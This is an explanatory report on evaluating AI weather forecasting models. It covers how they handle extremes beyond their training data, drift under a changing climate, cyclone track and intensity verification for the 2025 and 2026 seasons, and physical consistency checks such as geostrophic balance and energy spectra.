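Rand had just as little training data as noTC and still did well, so having less data doesn't explain noTC's failure. Smoothing alone can't explain the difference between the networks either, because they all share the same architecture and loss function. But the experiment tests a large jump, from Category 2 to Category 5. A weather service is more likely to face a storm slightly stronger than any in the training data. Removing only the storms below 970 hPa would come closer to that situation.

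### Dubai's rain in April 2024

In the Dubai study, Sun and colleagues examined a real event instead of retraining a model from scratch. ERA5 shows that an average of 60 mm of rain fell over a 100 km square around the city in 12 hours on 16 April 2024. The highest value there from 1979 to 2020 was 33 mm. The researchers estimate that such rain occurs about once in 150 years, with an uncertainty range from 38 to 140,000 years.

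Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both forecast a peak of more than 50 mm at about the right time. GraphCast's forecast from eight days ahead still exceeded 40 mm. FuXi predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. These comparisons use ERA5 as the truth, and its rainfall has known shortcomings, so they don't show how well the models matched rain gauges. ECMWF found that its physics-based model also forecast the event quite accurately, so the case is not evidence that learned models are better.

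GraphCast and AIFS could have succeeded by extrapolating from weaker storms near Dubai. The researchers argue instead for what they call translocation, learning from equally strong storms of the same type in other regions. They offer three pieces of evidence:

- The training data contain many such storms between 20°N and 50°N, with up to 126 mm of rain in 12 hours.
- The researchers calculated how a small change at each input location would affect GraphCast's and AIFS's rain forecast for Dubai six hours later. Distant locations had some influence in both models, so the networks are at least able to use remote information.
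- The researchers fine-tuned GraphCast on data for 2008–2017 in which they had capped the rain from similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm per 12 hours. The new version's forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, although it still predicted the storm's circulation correctly, and its global scores barely changed.

The fine-tuning result is the strongest evidence, since local extrapolation should not depend on rain in other regions. But GraphCast uses the same weights everywhere, so fine-tuning it on data in which these storms never bring more than 30 mm elsewhere could lower its forecast for Dubai even if the original skill came from a general relationship between moisture and rain. The experiment therefore shows that GraphCast applies what it learns about rainfall in one region to others, but not what it would have forecast if the strong storms had been missing from the start. Only retraining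 from random weights could show that, and the researchers considered it too expensive.

GraphCast also did badly on some events that were not new. For the five heaviest rain events of this type in the Northern Hemisphere from 2020 to 2023, each with 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included heavier rain. Smoothing probably explains part of this, as it does for FuXi, whose Dubai forecast was much better at a lead time of one day. An evaluator who finds a weak forecast of an unprecedented event should therefore check how the model does on strong events in its training data. If it underestimates those too, novelty may not be the cause.

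### Warmer and colder climates

A climate shift changes the background conditions of every forecast. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) ran AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather from every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. They took the starting states for 1955, which was 1.4 K colder than 2023, from ERA5, and those for 2023 from ECMWF's operational analysis. For 2049, they used a physics-based climate simulation that is 1.5 K warmer than 2023 and 2.9 K warmer than pre-industrial times.

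All three models made skilful ten-day forecasts in each climate. Their temperature RMSE for 2049 was comparable to that for 2023. It was higher for 1955, but ERA5 had far fewer observations to draw on for that year, so the colder climate may not be the only reason. The average error, however, drifted during the forecasts. These are the approximate global changes after ten days:

| Year | AIFS | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
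|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | +0.3 K | +0.3 K | −0.3 K |
| 2023 | near 0 | near 0 | −0.3 K |
| 2049 | −0.4 K | near 0 | −0.7 K |

AIFS drifted towards its training climate from both warmer and colder climates. Pangu-Weather cooled by about 0.3 K even in the present climate, so only about 0.4 K of its drift in 2049 is likely to come from the warmer climate. In 2049, GraphCast cooled the land and warmed the tropical oceans by amounts that cancel out in the global average, so evaluators should map the drift.

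The 2049 scores measure agreement with another model's simulation, since there are no observations for that year. The simulation uses a version of ECMWF's IFS, and AIFS and GraphCast were both fine-tuned on IFS data. Rackow and colleagues suggest that this may explain why AIFS had a lower error in the first two days of the 2049 forecasts than in the first two days of the 2023 forecasts.

A cold bias may already affect forecasts of recent weather. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, tested Pangu-Weather and the second version of FourCastNet on land temperatures in the winters from December 2020 to February 2025. Forecasts made nine days ahead were too cold on average, by 0.45 K for FourCastNet and 0.07 K for Pangu-Weather. The forecasts resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier. For the hottest 10 percent of temperatures, the cold bias grew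 to 0.91 K in FourCastNet and 0.34 K in Pangu-Weather. For the coldest 10 percent, FourCastNet had almost no bias and Pangu-Weather was 0.12 K too warm.

The researchers link this pattern to a shortage of modern heat in the training data. Smoothing combined with a general cold bias could also produce it. The forecasts started from American analyses but were scored against ERA5, so a lasting difference between the two datasets could account for some of the bias. Pangu-Weather's bias was also larger at two days (0.26 K) than at nine, whereas a steady drift towards an older climate would be expected to increase the bias over time.

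Adding carbon dioxide as an input does not necessarily remove such a bias. Landsberg and Barnes also tested ACE2, a learned climate model with this input, on 1996–2010, and it was 0.35 K too cold. Since ACE2's training data included warmer years after 2010, the error isn't simply due to extrapolating to a hotter world.

Results also depend on the type of network. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) placed the storm behind the 2017 Oroville Dam crisis in California in a future climate and compared AI forecasts with a physics-based simulation. Networks with the designs used in FourCastNet's first and second versions lost almost all of the effect of the changed climate within 24 hours.

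### Making events that have not happened

Researchers can also construct unprecedented events. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic to Canada in September 2022. They looked for a small change to its starting state that would send it west to the American coast, as happened with Hurricane Sandy in 2012. They used NeuralGCM, a hybrid model that combines physical equations with learned corrections. Software can calculate how each of its starting values affects the forecast, so the search can adjust all of them in a useful direction at once. The search minimised

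J = (h − g)² + αD + βN

Here h is the forecast height of the 1000 hPa pressure surface near where Sandy made landfall, and g is a very low target height, which corresponds to a deep storm. D measures the change to the starting temperatures, and N measures how much the state jumps in the first hour. The weights α and β set how strongly the search penalises D and N. Penalising N keeps noise out of the solution.

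After 1,000 rounds, the two-day forecast had a storm with a central pressure of 919 hPa near Sandy's landfall point. The unaltered forecast had a storm of 976 hPa near Nova Scotia. Sandy itself reached 940 hPa. Two finer versions of NeuralGCM, started from the same altered state, produced storms of 927 and 929 hPa in nearly the same place. The method also produced Sandy-like storms from four other hurricanes.

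These storms are possible in NeuralGCM, but the study gives no probability for them. None of 1,000 forecasts with similarly sized random changes to their starting conditions came close to the altered Fiona. The storm's strength also depends on how large a change the researchers choose to allow. With a penalty α five times as large, its pressure is 940 hPa instead of 919. The model used for the search has a 2.8° grid, which is far too coarse for a hurricane's core. The real Fiona's pressure was about 930 to 935 hPa, while the unaltered run gave 976 to 990, so the 919 hPa figure is not directly comparable with Sandy's measured pressure.

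Rare-event sampling can estimate the probability of extreme weather. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, ran 400 simulations of summer weather with PlaSim, a relatively simple physics-based climate model. At set times, a fast learned model, trained on 100 years of PlaSim output, forecast which simulations were heading for a heatwave. The algorithm copied those simulations and ended some of the others. It also adjusted how much each copy counted, so if it split one simulation into four, each copy would count a quarter as much.

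The researchers checked the results against 50,000 ordinary PlaSim simulations. The method gave accurate frequencies for week-long heatwaves in France and the American Midwest, even for events expected once in tens of thousands of years. The learned model was good enough to rank simulations a few weeks ahead, but when run alone 50,000 times, it gave wrong frequencies even for events expected once every few decades.

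Because PlaSim produced both the training data and the reference, the learned model's forecasts can be checked against a known truth. This comparison can show that a learned model fails on events rarer than those it trained on, although only within PlaSim's climate. For models trained on ERA5, there is no known truth about how an altered hurricane would develop. If a learned model and a physics-based model disagree about the altered Fiona, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The evidence against the learned model is stronger if several independently built physics-based models deepen the storm while the learned model's storm stops deepening near the lowest pressure in its training data.

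An evaluator should also run the unaltered storm, because otherwise a model that exaggerates every hurricane would appear to pass. Even a good result on both versions would not show how often the model misses real storms or raises false alarms. Hakim and Agrawal recommend rerunning their altered states in high-resolution physics-based models and adding known numbers of synthetic storms to training data. They have not tested other learned models on these storms.

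### Whether the result applies to current ensembles

FourCastNet is a deterministic model from 2022. In the cyclone study, Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same weakness because they learn in basically the same way. The Dubai results fit this view, since GraphCast seems to transfer knowledge between regions and showed no sign of extrapolating. But the Oroville test suggests that FourCastNet's design may be unusually poor at handling unfamiliar conditions. Current ensembles also learn to predict a range of outcomes, so some members might predict storms stronger than any in the training data.

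Good forecasts of recent cyclones do not show that a model can forecast events missing from its training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three learned ensembles on 178 cyclones and found that the operational ones outperformed the IFS ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than globally. But the training data for these models presumably included strong cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system with up to 1,000 members, which represents rare events better than 50 members can, but extra members will not help if the model assigns no probability to storms beyond its training data.

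Until someone tests this, it is reasonable to assume that a current ensemble may underestimate the intensity of a cyclone stronger than any in its training data. FourCastNet's results do not show by how much.

Repeating the experiment on FourCastNet is feasible. Training one network took about seven days on four A100 processors, or 28 processor-days, so all 25 took about 700 processor-days. A smaller version with one network each for Full, noTC and Rand would take about 84, but it could not show how much the results vary with the random starting weights.

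The developer of a current ensemble would need at least two new training runs, one without strong storms and one with the same amount of data removed at random. The existing model could serve as the version trained on all the data if its training procedure was otherwise identical. Sun and colleagues call retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch very expensive but give no figure. Models trained on several datasets need extra work. Aurora's developer, for example, would have to remove strong cyclones from ERA5 and also from the forecasts and climate simulations used in pretraining.

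A weather service that can't pay for this could try capped fine-tuning, as in the Dubai study, or retrain a smaller version of the model. Neither would fully replace a test of the operational model. Before buying a system, the service can at least ask whether the developer has trained a version without the strongest storms, and request that version's forecasts of those storms.

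## Checking forecasts of cyclones and other storms

Retraining a model with strong cyclones left out of its data takes a lot of computing, but every hurricane season brings new storms that no existing model has trained on. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. After each season, it compares their errors with those of the models its forecasters used, which in 2025 included learned models for the first time. In the Atlantic, Google DeepMind's model had smaller track errors than the official forecast up to four days ahead. Its wind forecasts were about as good as the official ones in the Atlantic and worse in the eastern Pacific.

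### Why track and intensity have separate scores

The large-scale winds around a tropical cyclone steer it. The pressure patterns behind those winds are often more than 1,000 km across, so even a fairly coarse global model can represent them. The cyclone's strongest winds blow in a ring around the eye that may be only a few tens of kilometres wide. ERA5's grid is too coarse to resolve such a ring, so a network trained on ERA5 can predict a cyclone's position correctly but underestimate its strength.

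An accurate track forecast is also weak evidence that the wind forecast is accurate. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, the October 2026 preprint on 178 cyclones, compared track and wind errors in individual ensemble members. Members with larger track errors tended to have larger wind errors, but the correlation was only 0.23 to 0.43, depending on the model and the years. Even at 0.43, track error accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in wind error.

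### How the hurricane centre keeps score

After each storm, NHC specialists reconstruct its path and strength. This "best track" gives the position of the centre and the maximum one-minute wind every six hours. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, define the two errors as follows:

- Track error is the distance over the Earth's surface between the forecast centre and the best-track centre, in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km).
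- Intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast and best-track maximum wind, in knots (1 knot is 1.85 km/h).

Specialists deliberately smooth short wobbles out of a storm's best track, so the track can be 5 to 10 miles or more from a clearly visible eye. The average official forecast error at 12 hours is only about 20 nautical miles, so small differences between models at that lead time are hard to interpret.

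Some seasons are harder to forecast than others, so NHC also computes skill, the percentage improvement on a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b

Here e_f is the error of the forecast and e_b is the error of a baseline, a statistical model that uses past storms and the current storm's behaviour but no information about the surrounding atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, the three-day track error was 293.5 nautical miles for the baseline and 81.4 for the official forecast, which gives a skill of 72 percent.

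Track error combines errors in place and time. If a storm moves at 20 km/h and a model predicts exactly the right path but puts the storm six hours behind, the track error is 120 km. People preparing for landfall need to know which kind of error a model tends to make, so evaluators should score landfall time and place separately.

NHC counts a forecast only if the system was a tropical cyclone both when the forecast started and at the time being forecast. A model's score therefore doesn't get worse when it predicts that a storm will last longer than it does, or predicts one that never forms.

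NHC also scores models on the output that was available to forecasters at the time. The noon UTC run of the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main American physics-based model, finishes at about 4 p.m., an hour after the official forecast goes out, so NHC scores an earlier run, shifted to match the storm's current position and strength.

### Where the learned ensembles put the storm

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* tested ensemble forecasts of storms worldwide that reached hurricane strength. For 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, it compared the IFS ensemble with GenCast and FourCastNet 3, both trained only on ERA5. For 53 storms from 2025, it compared the IFS ensemble with operational GenCast and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2. These two AI models had a final round of training on HRES-fc0.

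The researchers turned the ensemble members' forecast positions into a smooth probability map and scored it by the negative logarithm of the density at the storm's actual position, so lower scores are better. They did not score the average track because it can run between two groups of members, where no member put the storm.

| Storms | Learned ensemble | Better location score than the IFS ensemble |
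|---|---|---|
| 106 from 2021–2023 | FourCastNet 3 | 58% of storms |
| 106 from 2021–2023 | GenCast | 68% |
| 41 from 2025 | GenCast, operational | 78% |
| 41 from 2025 | FGN | about 90% |

In 2025 the average score was 12.13 for FGN and 13.06 for the IFS ensemble. The scale is logarithmic, so this difference of 0.93 means that FGN typically gave the true position about 2.5 times as much probability density as the IFS ensemble did. For GenCast in the earlier years, the same calculation gives a factor of only 1.2.

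The 90 percent figure is 37 of 41 storms. If the storms were independent, a standard (Wilson) 95 percent interval would run from 77 to 96 percent. But storms in one season share the same large-scale weather patterns and the same version of the IFS, so 41 storms may contain no more information than, say, 20 independent ones. With 18 wins out of 20, the interval widens to between 70 and 97 percent. FGN would still be ahead, but quoting only the 90 percent figure makes the size of its lead look much more certain than it is.

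The score also leaves out some failures. It covers only members in which the tracking software found the storm, which were 79 percent of FGN's members and 66 percent of the IFS ensemble's. The researchers dropped 12 of the 53 storms from 2025 because at least one model had too few such members. The test also can't measure how often a model forecasts a hurricane that never forms, because the researchers chose storms that they knew had become hurricanes.

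Learned ensembles do not always score better in other tests. The preprint cites TCBench, a cyclone benchmark in which the American physics-based ensemble had a better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for track than the learned ensembles tested. The two results do not contradict each other, because the models, seasons and scoring rules differed, but they are a reason not to treat all AI models as one group.

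### Peak winds and the wind-pressure test

FGN and GenCast also located the strongest winds more accurately than the IFS ensemble did. The researchers marked the windiest tenth of the area around each storm, using a separate threshold for each model so that weak winds throughout a model's forecast would not lower its score. FGN's areas matched those in HRES-fc0 best at nearly all lead times.

At short and intermediate lead times, both learned models underestimated the maximum wind in HRES-fc0, while the IFS ensemble's average error stayed below 10 percent. The learned models' winds and pressures remained closer to those in ERA5, even though they trained on HRES-fc0 last. This suggests that training on ERA5 had a lasting effect, but the study did not include a version of either model trained without it. Both learned ensembles also had too little spread in their winds, while the IFS ensemble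 had too much.

A storm with lower central pressure usually has stronger winds, and the researchers checked whether the learned models reproduced this. They calculated the rank correlation between each member's lowest pressure and strongest wind near the storm. The correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 for HRES-fc0. FGN's result is notable because its training scored each variable at each grid point separately and never directly rewarded realistic combinations.

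Passing this test shows that, although these models make storms too weak, their deeper storms still have the stronger winds. A statistical correction might therefore recover some of the missing strength. However, the test compares only ranks, so it can't show whether the wind speeds are right. A model that halved every wind speed would get the same correlation.

### Track errors in the 2025 season

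The NHC verification compares all models on the same set of forecasts. These are the average Atlantic track errors in nautical miles:

| Forecast | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, ensemble mean | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| HCCA consensus | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
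| GFS, ensemble mean | 40.1 | 68.4 | 100.4 | 146.4 | 192.3 |
| GFS, single run | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 135 | 103 | 78 | 59 |

DeepMind's errors were 15 to 18 percent smaller than the official forecast's from one to three days ahead, but only 2 percent smaller on day 4. On day 5, DeepMind was less accurate than both the official forecast and HCCA, a consensus aid that weights several models and corrects for their past biases.

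DeepMind's ensemble mean had a 34 percent smaller error than the GFS ensemble mean at three days and a 10 percent smaller error at five days. Its day 5 error was 52 percent smaller than that of the single GFS run, but comparing an ensemble mean with a single run favours the mean.

Hurricane Melissa alone does not explain the GFS's poor season. Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025* reports that the average five-day GFS error for Melissa was more than 500 miles (about 434 nautical miles), because the model kept predicting a turn out to sea. But even if a third of the 59 forecasts were for Melissa, the GFS error for the other storms would still average about 325 nautical miles.

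The 59 forecasts come from far fewer storms. The comparison leaves out the first two of the season's 13 named storms because DeepMind's model was not yet available, so at most 11 storms contributed. A cyclone that lasts ten days yields about 20 five-day forecasts, one every six hours, so three such storms could supply the whole sample. With so few storms, the differences of a few nautical miles between the leading forecasts on day 5 are too small to rank them.

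In the eastern Pacific, by contrast, DeepMind's model roughly tied with the official forecast for the first day and a half and was more accurate after that. Over 49 forecasts, its five-day error was 87.3 nautical miles, compared with 111.9 for the official forecast, 121.3 for HCCA and 159.1 for the single GFS run. An evaluator who had seen results from only one ocean would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the lead time at which the model helps most.

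These figures allow a rough check of Google DeepMind's (2026) claim that its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In the Atlantic, its three-day error (66.5) was close to ECMWF's two-day error (65.2), but by day 5 the two models were equally accurate and the one-day advantage was gone. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's five-day forecast was better than ECMWF's four-day forecast. DeepMind's three-day Atlantic forecast was about as accurate as the official forecast at a lead time nine hours shorter.

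The official forecast isn't independent of DeepMind's, however. NHC forecasters could consult DeepMind's earlier runs before issuing their own forecast, so some of the official forecast's accuracy may come from DeepMind's model.

### Intensity errors in the 2025 season

These are the average intensity errors in knots:

| Forecast | Atlantic 24 h | 72 h | 120 h | E. Pacific 24 h | 72 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
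| DeepMind | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| Official forecast | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| HCCA consensus | 9.2 | 17.7 | 21.3 | 7.2 | 11.3 | 14.1 |
| HAFS-A, physics-based | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
| GFS, single run | 12.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 | 11.4 | 17.1 | 18.5 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| Statistical baseline | 13.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 | 11.7 | 19.3 | 24.3 |

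HAFS-A, a version of an American regional hurricane model, had the smallest errors in the eastern Pacific on days 4 and 5. This is the clearest example in the report of a physics-based model performing best. DeepMind's model tied with the official forecast in the Atlantic at three days but had a 23 percent larger error in the eastern Pacific.

ECMWF's physics-based model did little better than the baseline in the Atlantic and worse in the eastern Pacific, so weak skill on intensity is not limited to learned models. This result also casts doubt on HRES-fc0 as a reference for peak winds, because HRES-fc0 comes from the same forecasting system. The IFS ensemble's small wind error in the preprint shows that its winds agree with ECMWF's own analysis, but not necessarily with those of real hurricanes.

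DeepMind's result in the Atlantic seems to conflict with the weak winds found in FGN. The likely explanation is the training data. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that the model used that season was also trained on 45 years of cyclone records. The abstract of DeepMind's 2026 paper in *Nature*, reproduced in Human Progress' *AI Extends Lead Time for Global Tropical Cyclone Forecasts*, likewise lists a global database of historical cyclones alongside the usual analyses. These records include estimates of peak winds that a coarse grid can't represent. The preprint took FGN's winds from its gridded output. The two tests used different storms and different definitions of wind, so comparing them can't establish that the cyclone records made the difference. Anyone using an intensity forecast from a learned model should still check whether it comes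 from a cyclone-specific output or from the gridded wind field.

Without a correction, ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, had smaller track errors than the official forecast in 2025 but essentially no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that in August 2026 ECMWF introduced a post-processing step that cut the intensity error to a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms. This step applies only to the single AIFS run, so winds in the AIFS ensemble are still likely to be too weak.

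The hardest cases are storms that strengthen quickly. NHC defines rapid intensification as an increase in maximum wind of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025, and they accounted for about a tenth of all forecasts. These episodes help explain why errors in official intensity forecasts for 60 hours ahead and beyond were 40 to 50 percent larger than the five-year average, although the baseline's errors rose even more.

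For these episodes, Cangialosi and colleagues use the critical success index:

CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

A forecaster with 10 hits, 5 misses and 5 false alarms scores 0.5 on the index, and a perfect forecaster scores 1. In both oceans, the official forecast scored higher over 2023 to 2025 than the models it was compared with. DeepMind's model entered service only in June 2025, so a three-year comparison cannot show whether forecasters still beat it at predicting rapid intensification.

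### The 2026 season so far

Early figures for 2026 favour DeepMind more strongly. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, compiled errors up to 6 September for the Atlantic and for the eastern and central Pacific together. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's five-day track error was as much as 30 percent smaller than the official forecast's. Its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were the most accurate.

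The 30 percent figure is little evidence of forecast skill for Atlantic hurricanes. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts 10 named Atlantic storms but only one hurricane, Isaias, which came in October. Every hurricane in Franklin's September sample was therefore in the Pacific. DeepMind already had a 22 percent lead there at five days in 2025. The eastern Pacific alone had 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes that season, according to WPTV's *Atlantic hurricane season ends with one hurricane* (2026). NHC published its 2025 verification in March 2026, so official figures for 2026 will probably appear in spring 2027.

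Learned models clearly succeeded in forecasting Isaias, which came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes preliminary results from HurriLab, a weather technology company. The physics-based ensembles from ECMWF and the United States put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late, with track errors more than double the five-year average. Three days ahead, DeepMind predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. HurriLab ranked the ensembles by the energy score, which has the same form as CRPS but uses distances between positions on a map. DeepMind's models came first, followed by the learned ensembles from ECMWF and the United States, with both physics-based ensembles well behind.

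NHC director Michael Brennan said the official forecast of Isaias's intensity was 20 to 40 percent more accurate than DeepMind's, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026). A model with a good season average can still forecast an individual storm's track poorly, as Brennan said DeepMind did for Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific.

DeepMind's model had the smallest overall track error for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, but its forecasts jumped back and forth from one run to the next. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin judged that it had settled on the correct track sooner. Average errors don't show these jumps. Emergency managers can't keep reversing an evacuation, so NHC also measures how much each forecast changes between cycles. At four and five days, the official forecasts for 2023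 to 2025 were more consistent than those of any model NHC compared, but the comparison did not include DeepMind's.

Comparisons with consensus forecasts will become harder to interpret. NHC added DeepMind's model to some of its track and intensity consensus aids in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). If one of those aids beats DeepMind's model, it may do so partly because it includes that model's forecasts.

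### Storms outside the tropics

AI models may underestimate the wind in European windstorms too. Every AI model of the time except Aurora reportedly missed the peak wind of Storm Ciarán. Hurricane statistics cannot show how large the problem is, because the strongest winds in a winter storm can be far from its centre. A service that issues windstorm warnings needs a separate test that compares forecasts with measured gusts and covers enough storms to count false alarms.

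### Which forecast to use for which property

The evidence supports different guidance for different properties of a storm:

| Property | Guidance with the best record | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 1–3 days | DeepMind's ensemble mean | 103 to 170 forecasts at each lead time, from at most 11 named storms |
| Atlantic track, 5 days | No clear leader among DeepMind, ECMWF, HCCA and the official forecast | 59 forecasts |
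| Eastern Pacific track, 2–5 days | DeepMind's ensemble mean | 49 to 116 forecasts in 2025; preliminary 2026 figures agree |
| Time and place of landfall | Learned ensembles | One storm, Isaias |
| Peak wind, Atlantic | Official forecast, with DeepMind's cyclone output close behind | 59 to 195 forecasts in 2025; Isaias favoured the official forecast |
| Peak wind, eastern Pacific, 4–5 days | HAFS-A | 66 and 49 forecasts |
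| Rapid intensification | Official forecast | Three seasons, probably without DeepMind |
| Peak wind read from a learned model's grid | None; expect it to be too weak | 53 storms in 2025, for FGN and GenCast |

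## Checking whether the forecast obeys atmospheric physics

The link between low pressure and strong wind in cyclones is one of several physical relationships that a realistic forecast should reproduce. Evaluators need to test these relationships separately from accuracy, because a forecast can have a low average error and still show an atmosphere that could not exist. Suppose a cold front has a 50 percent chance of reaching a town by noon tomorrow. The air will be saturated either way, at 10 °C if the front has arrived and 20 °C if it has not. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error averages the two outcomes. It has a temperature of 15 °C and an average amount of water vapour, which gives a relative humidity of about 105 percent. In real air, the excess vapour would condense into fog or cloud.

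This does little harm to someone who only wants a good temperature estimate. It matters more to a forecaster who reads the map as one possible state of the atmosphere and uses its winds to work out where air will rise and produce rain, or to a service that feeds the forecast into another model, such as a wave model.

### Balance between wind and pressure

Outside the tropics, large-scale winds above the surface blow nearly parallel to lines of equal pressure, because the force from pressure differences and the effect of the Earth's rotation almost cancel. Meteorologists call this geostrophic balance. The wind that satisfies it exactly is

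V_g = (1/f) k × ∇Φ

Φ is the height of a pressure surface multiplied by gravity, and ∇Φ is the gradient of Φ along that surface. The factor f equals 2Ω sin φ, where Ω is the Earth's rotation rate and φ is the latitude, and "k ×" rotates ∇Φ by 90 degrees. At 45° latitude, a pressure surface that drops 100 m over 500 km gives a wind of 19 m/s.

The rest of the wind is called ageostrophic. It is usually the smaller part, but it is mostly what brings air together and forces it to rise. Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026), in *Extremes on Rewind*, measure it by dividing the average ageostrophic wind speed between 30° and 60° latitude by the average speed of the full wind. They average before dividing so that places with almost no wind do not dominate. Because the balance is only approximate, the correct ratio is above zero, so they compare the result with ERA5. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid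 deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) restricts the test to grid points with a Rossby number below 0.1, where the balance should nearly hold because the air's acceleration is small compared with the effect of the Earth's rotation.

Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, compared Pangu-Weather with the IFS over three days in September 2023. The IFS's geostrophic and ageostrophic winds stayed close to ERA5 at lead times up to five days. In Pangu-Weather both were too weak and weakened further with lead time. The ageostrophic wind weakened proportionally more, so the forecasts were closer to geostrophic balance than the atmosphere is. Some of this may be a side effect of smoothing, because small-scale motions are less balanced than large ones and removing them lowers the ratio of ageostrophic to geostrophic wind. An evaluator can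 check this by smoothing ERA5 to the same degree before comparing.

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) adds two related checks for the middle latitudes. One tests whether the wind spreads out or comes together much less strongly than it rotates. The other tests whether the change of wind with height matches the horizontal change in temperature, which can reveal temperatures and winds that are each plausible but inconsistent with each other.

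### Energy at small scales

Evaluators measure how much detail a forecast contains by splitting its wind field into waves of different lengths and computing the kinetic energy of each. In the real atmosphere, the energy falls to roughly an eighth each time the wavelength halves, down to wavelengths of about 400 km, and falls more slowly below that. Small scales therefore contribute little to the average error, and a model can lose most of its small-scale detail without scoring worse.

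Bonavita found that the IFS kept nearly the same energy at every lead time and matched ERA5 down to wavelengths of about 200 km. Pangu-Weather lost energy at wavelengths below 500 to 700 km, although its grid points are only about 28 km apart. In forecasts of Typhoon Doksuri in July 2023, made five and a half days ahead, Pangu-Weather gave a central pressure of 986 hPa, compared with 957 hPa in the IFS and 944 hPa in reality.

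Averaging over uncertain outcomes cannot fully explain this smoothness. Bonavita also examined the IFS ensemble mean, which is such an average, and found that it still had almost all of ERA5's energy after 12 to 24 hours. By then, Pangu-Weather had lost much of its small-scale energy. At five days, Pangu-Weather had more energy in large weather systems than the ensemble mean did. It was therefore too smooth early on, and not smooth enough later, to be a good estimate of the conditional mean.

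Other learned models lose energy at different scales. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) compared six of them with ICON, a German physics-based model. FourCastNet already had too little energy at 2,000 km and most of the others fell short somewhere between 1,000 and 500 km, while GenCast kept its energy down to about 300 km. Most had about as much small-scale energy as ICON run on an 80 km grid, so a fine output grid does not mean that such a model will produce sharp fronts. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues, 2023) examined Storm Ciarán and found that none of the learned models tested reproduced the sharp temperature contrast along the front that wrapped around the storm.

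A model can also have the right amount of energy at each scale without transferring energy between scales correctly. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues tested four learned or hybrid ensembles in five-day forecasts from a single date. In the IFS ensemble, small scales lost energy and the largest scales gained it, as theory predicts for large-scale flow on a rotating planet. The ensembles of AIFS, GenCast and FourCastNet 3 had realistic totals but did not show this transfer, and in AIFS and GenCast energy built up at the smallest scales. The hybrid NeuralGCM showed the transfer but had too little energy at intermediate scales.

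This evidence is indirect because the researchers measured how the energy at each scale changed, and heating and friction change it too. The learned models also started from ERA5, while the IFS ensemble started from its own analyses. A model that normally produces sharper fields than ERA5 would gain small-scale energy simply because it started from ERA5.

### Conservation of mass and moisture

The total mass of dry air should stay constant during a forecast. The total amount of water in the atmosphere, W, should change only through evaporation E and precipitation P:

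dW/dt = E − P

Suppose W rises by the equivalent of 0.5 mm of rain over the whole globe in a day, while evaporation and precipitation are both 3 mm. The model has then created about 255 cubic kilometres of water from nothing.

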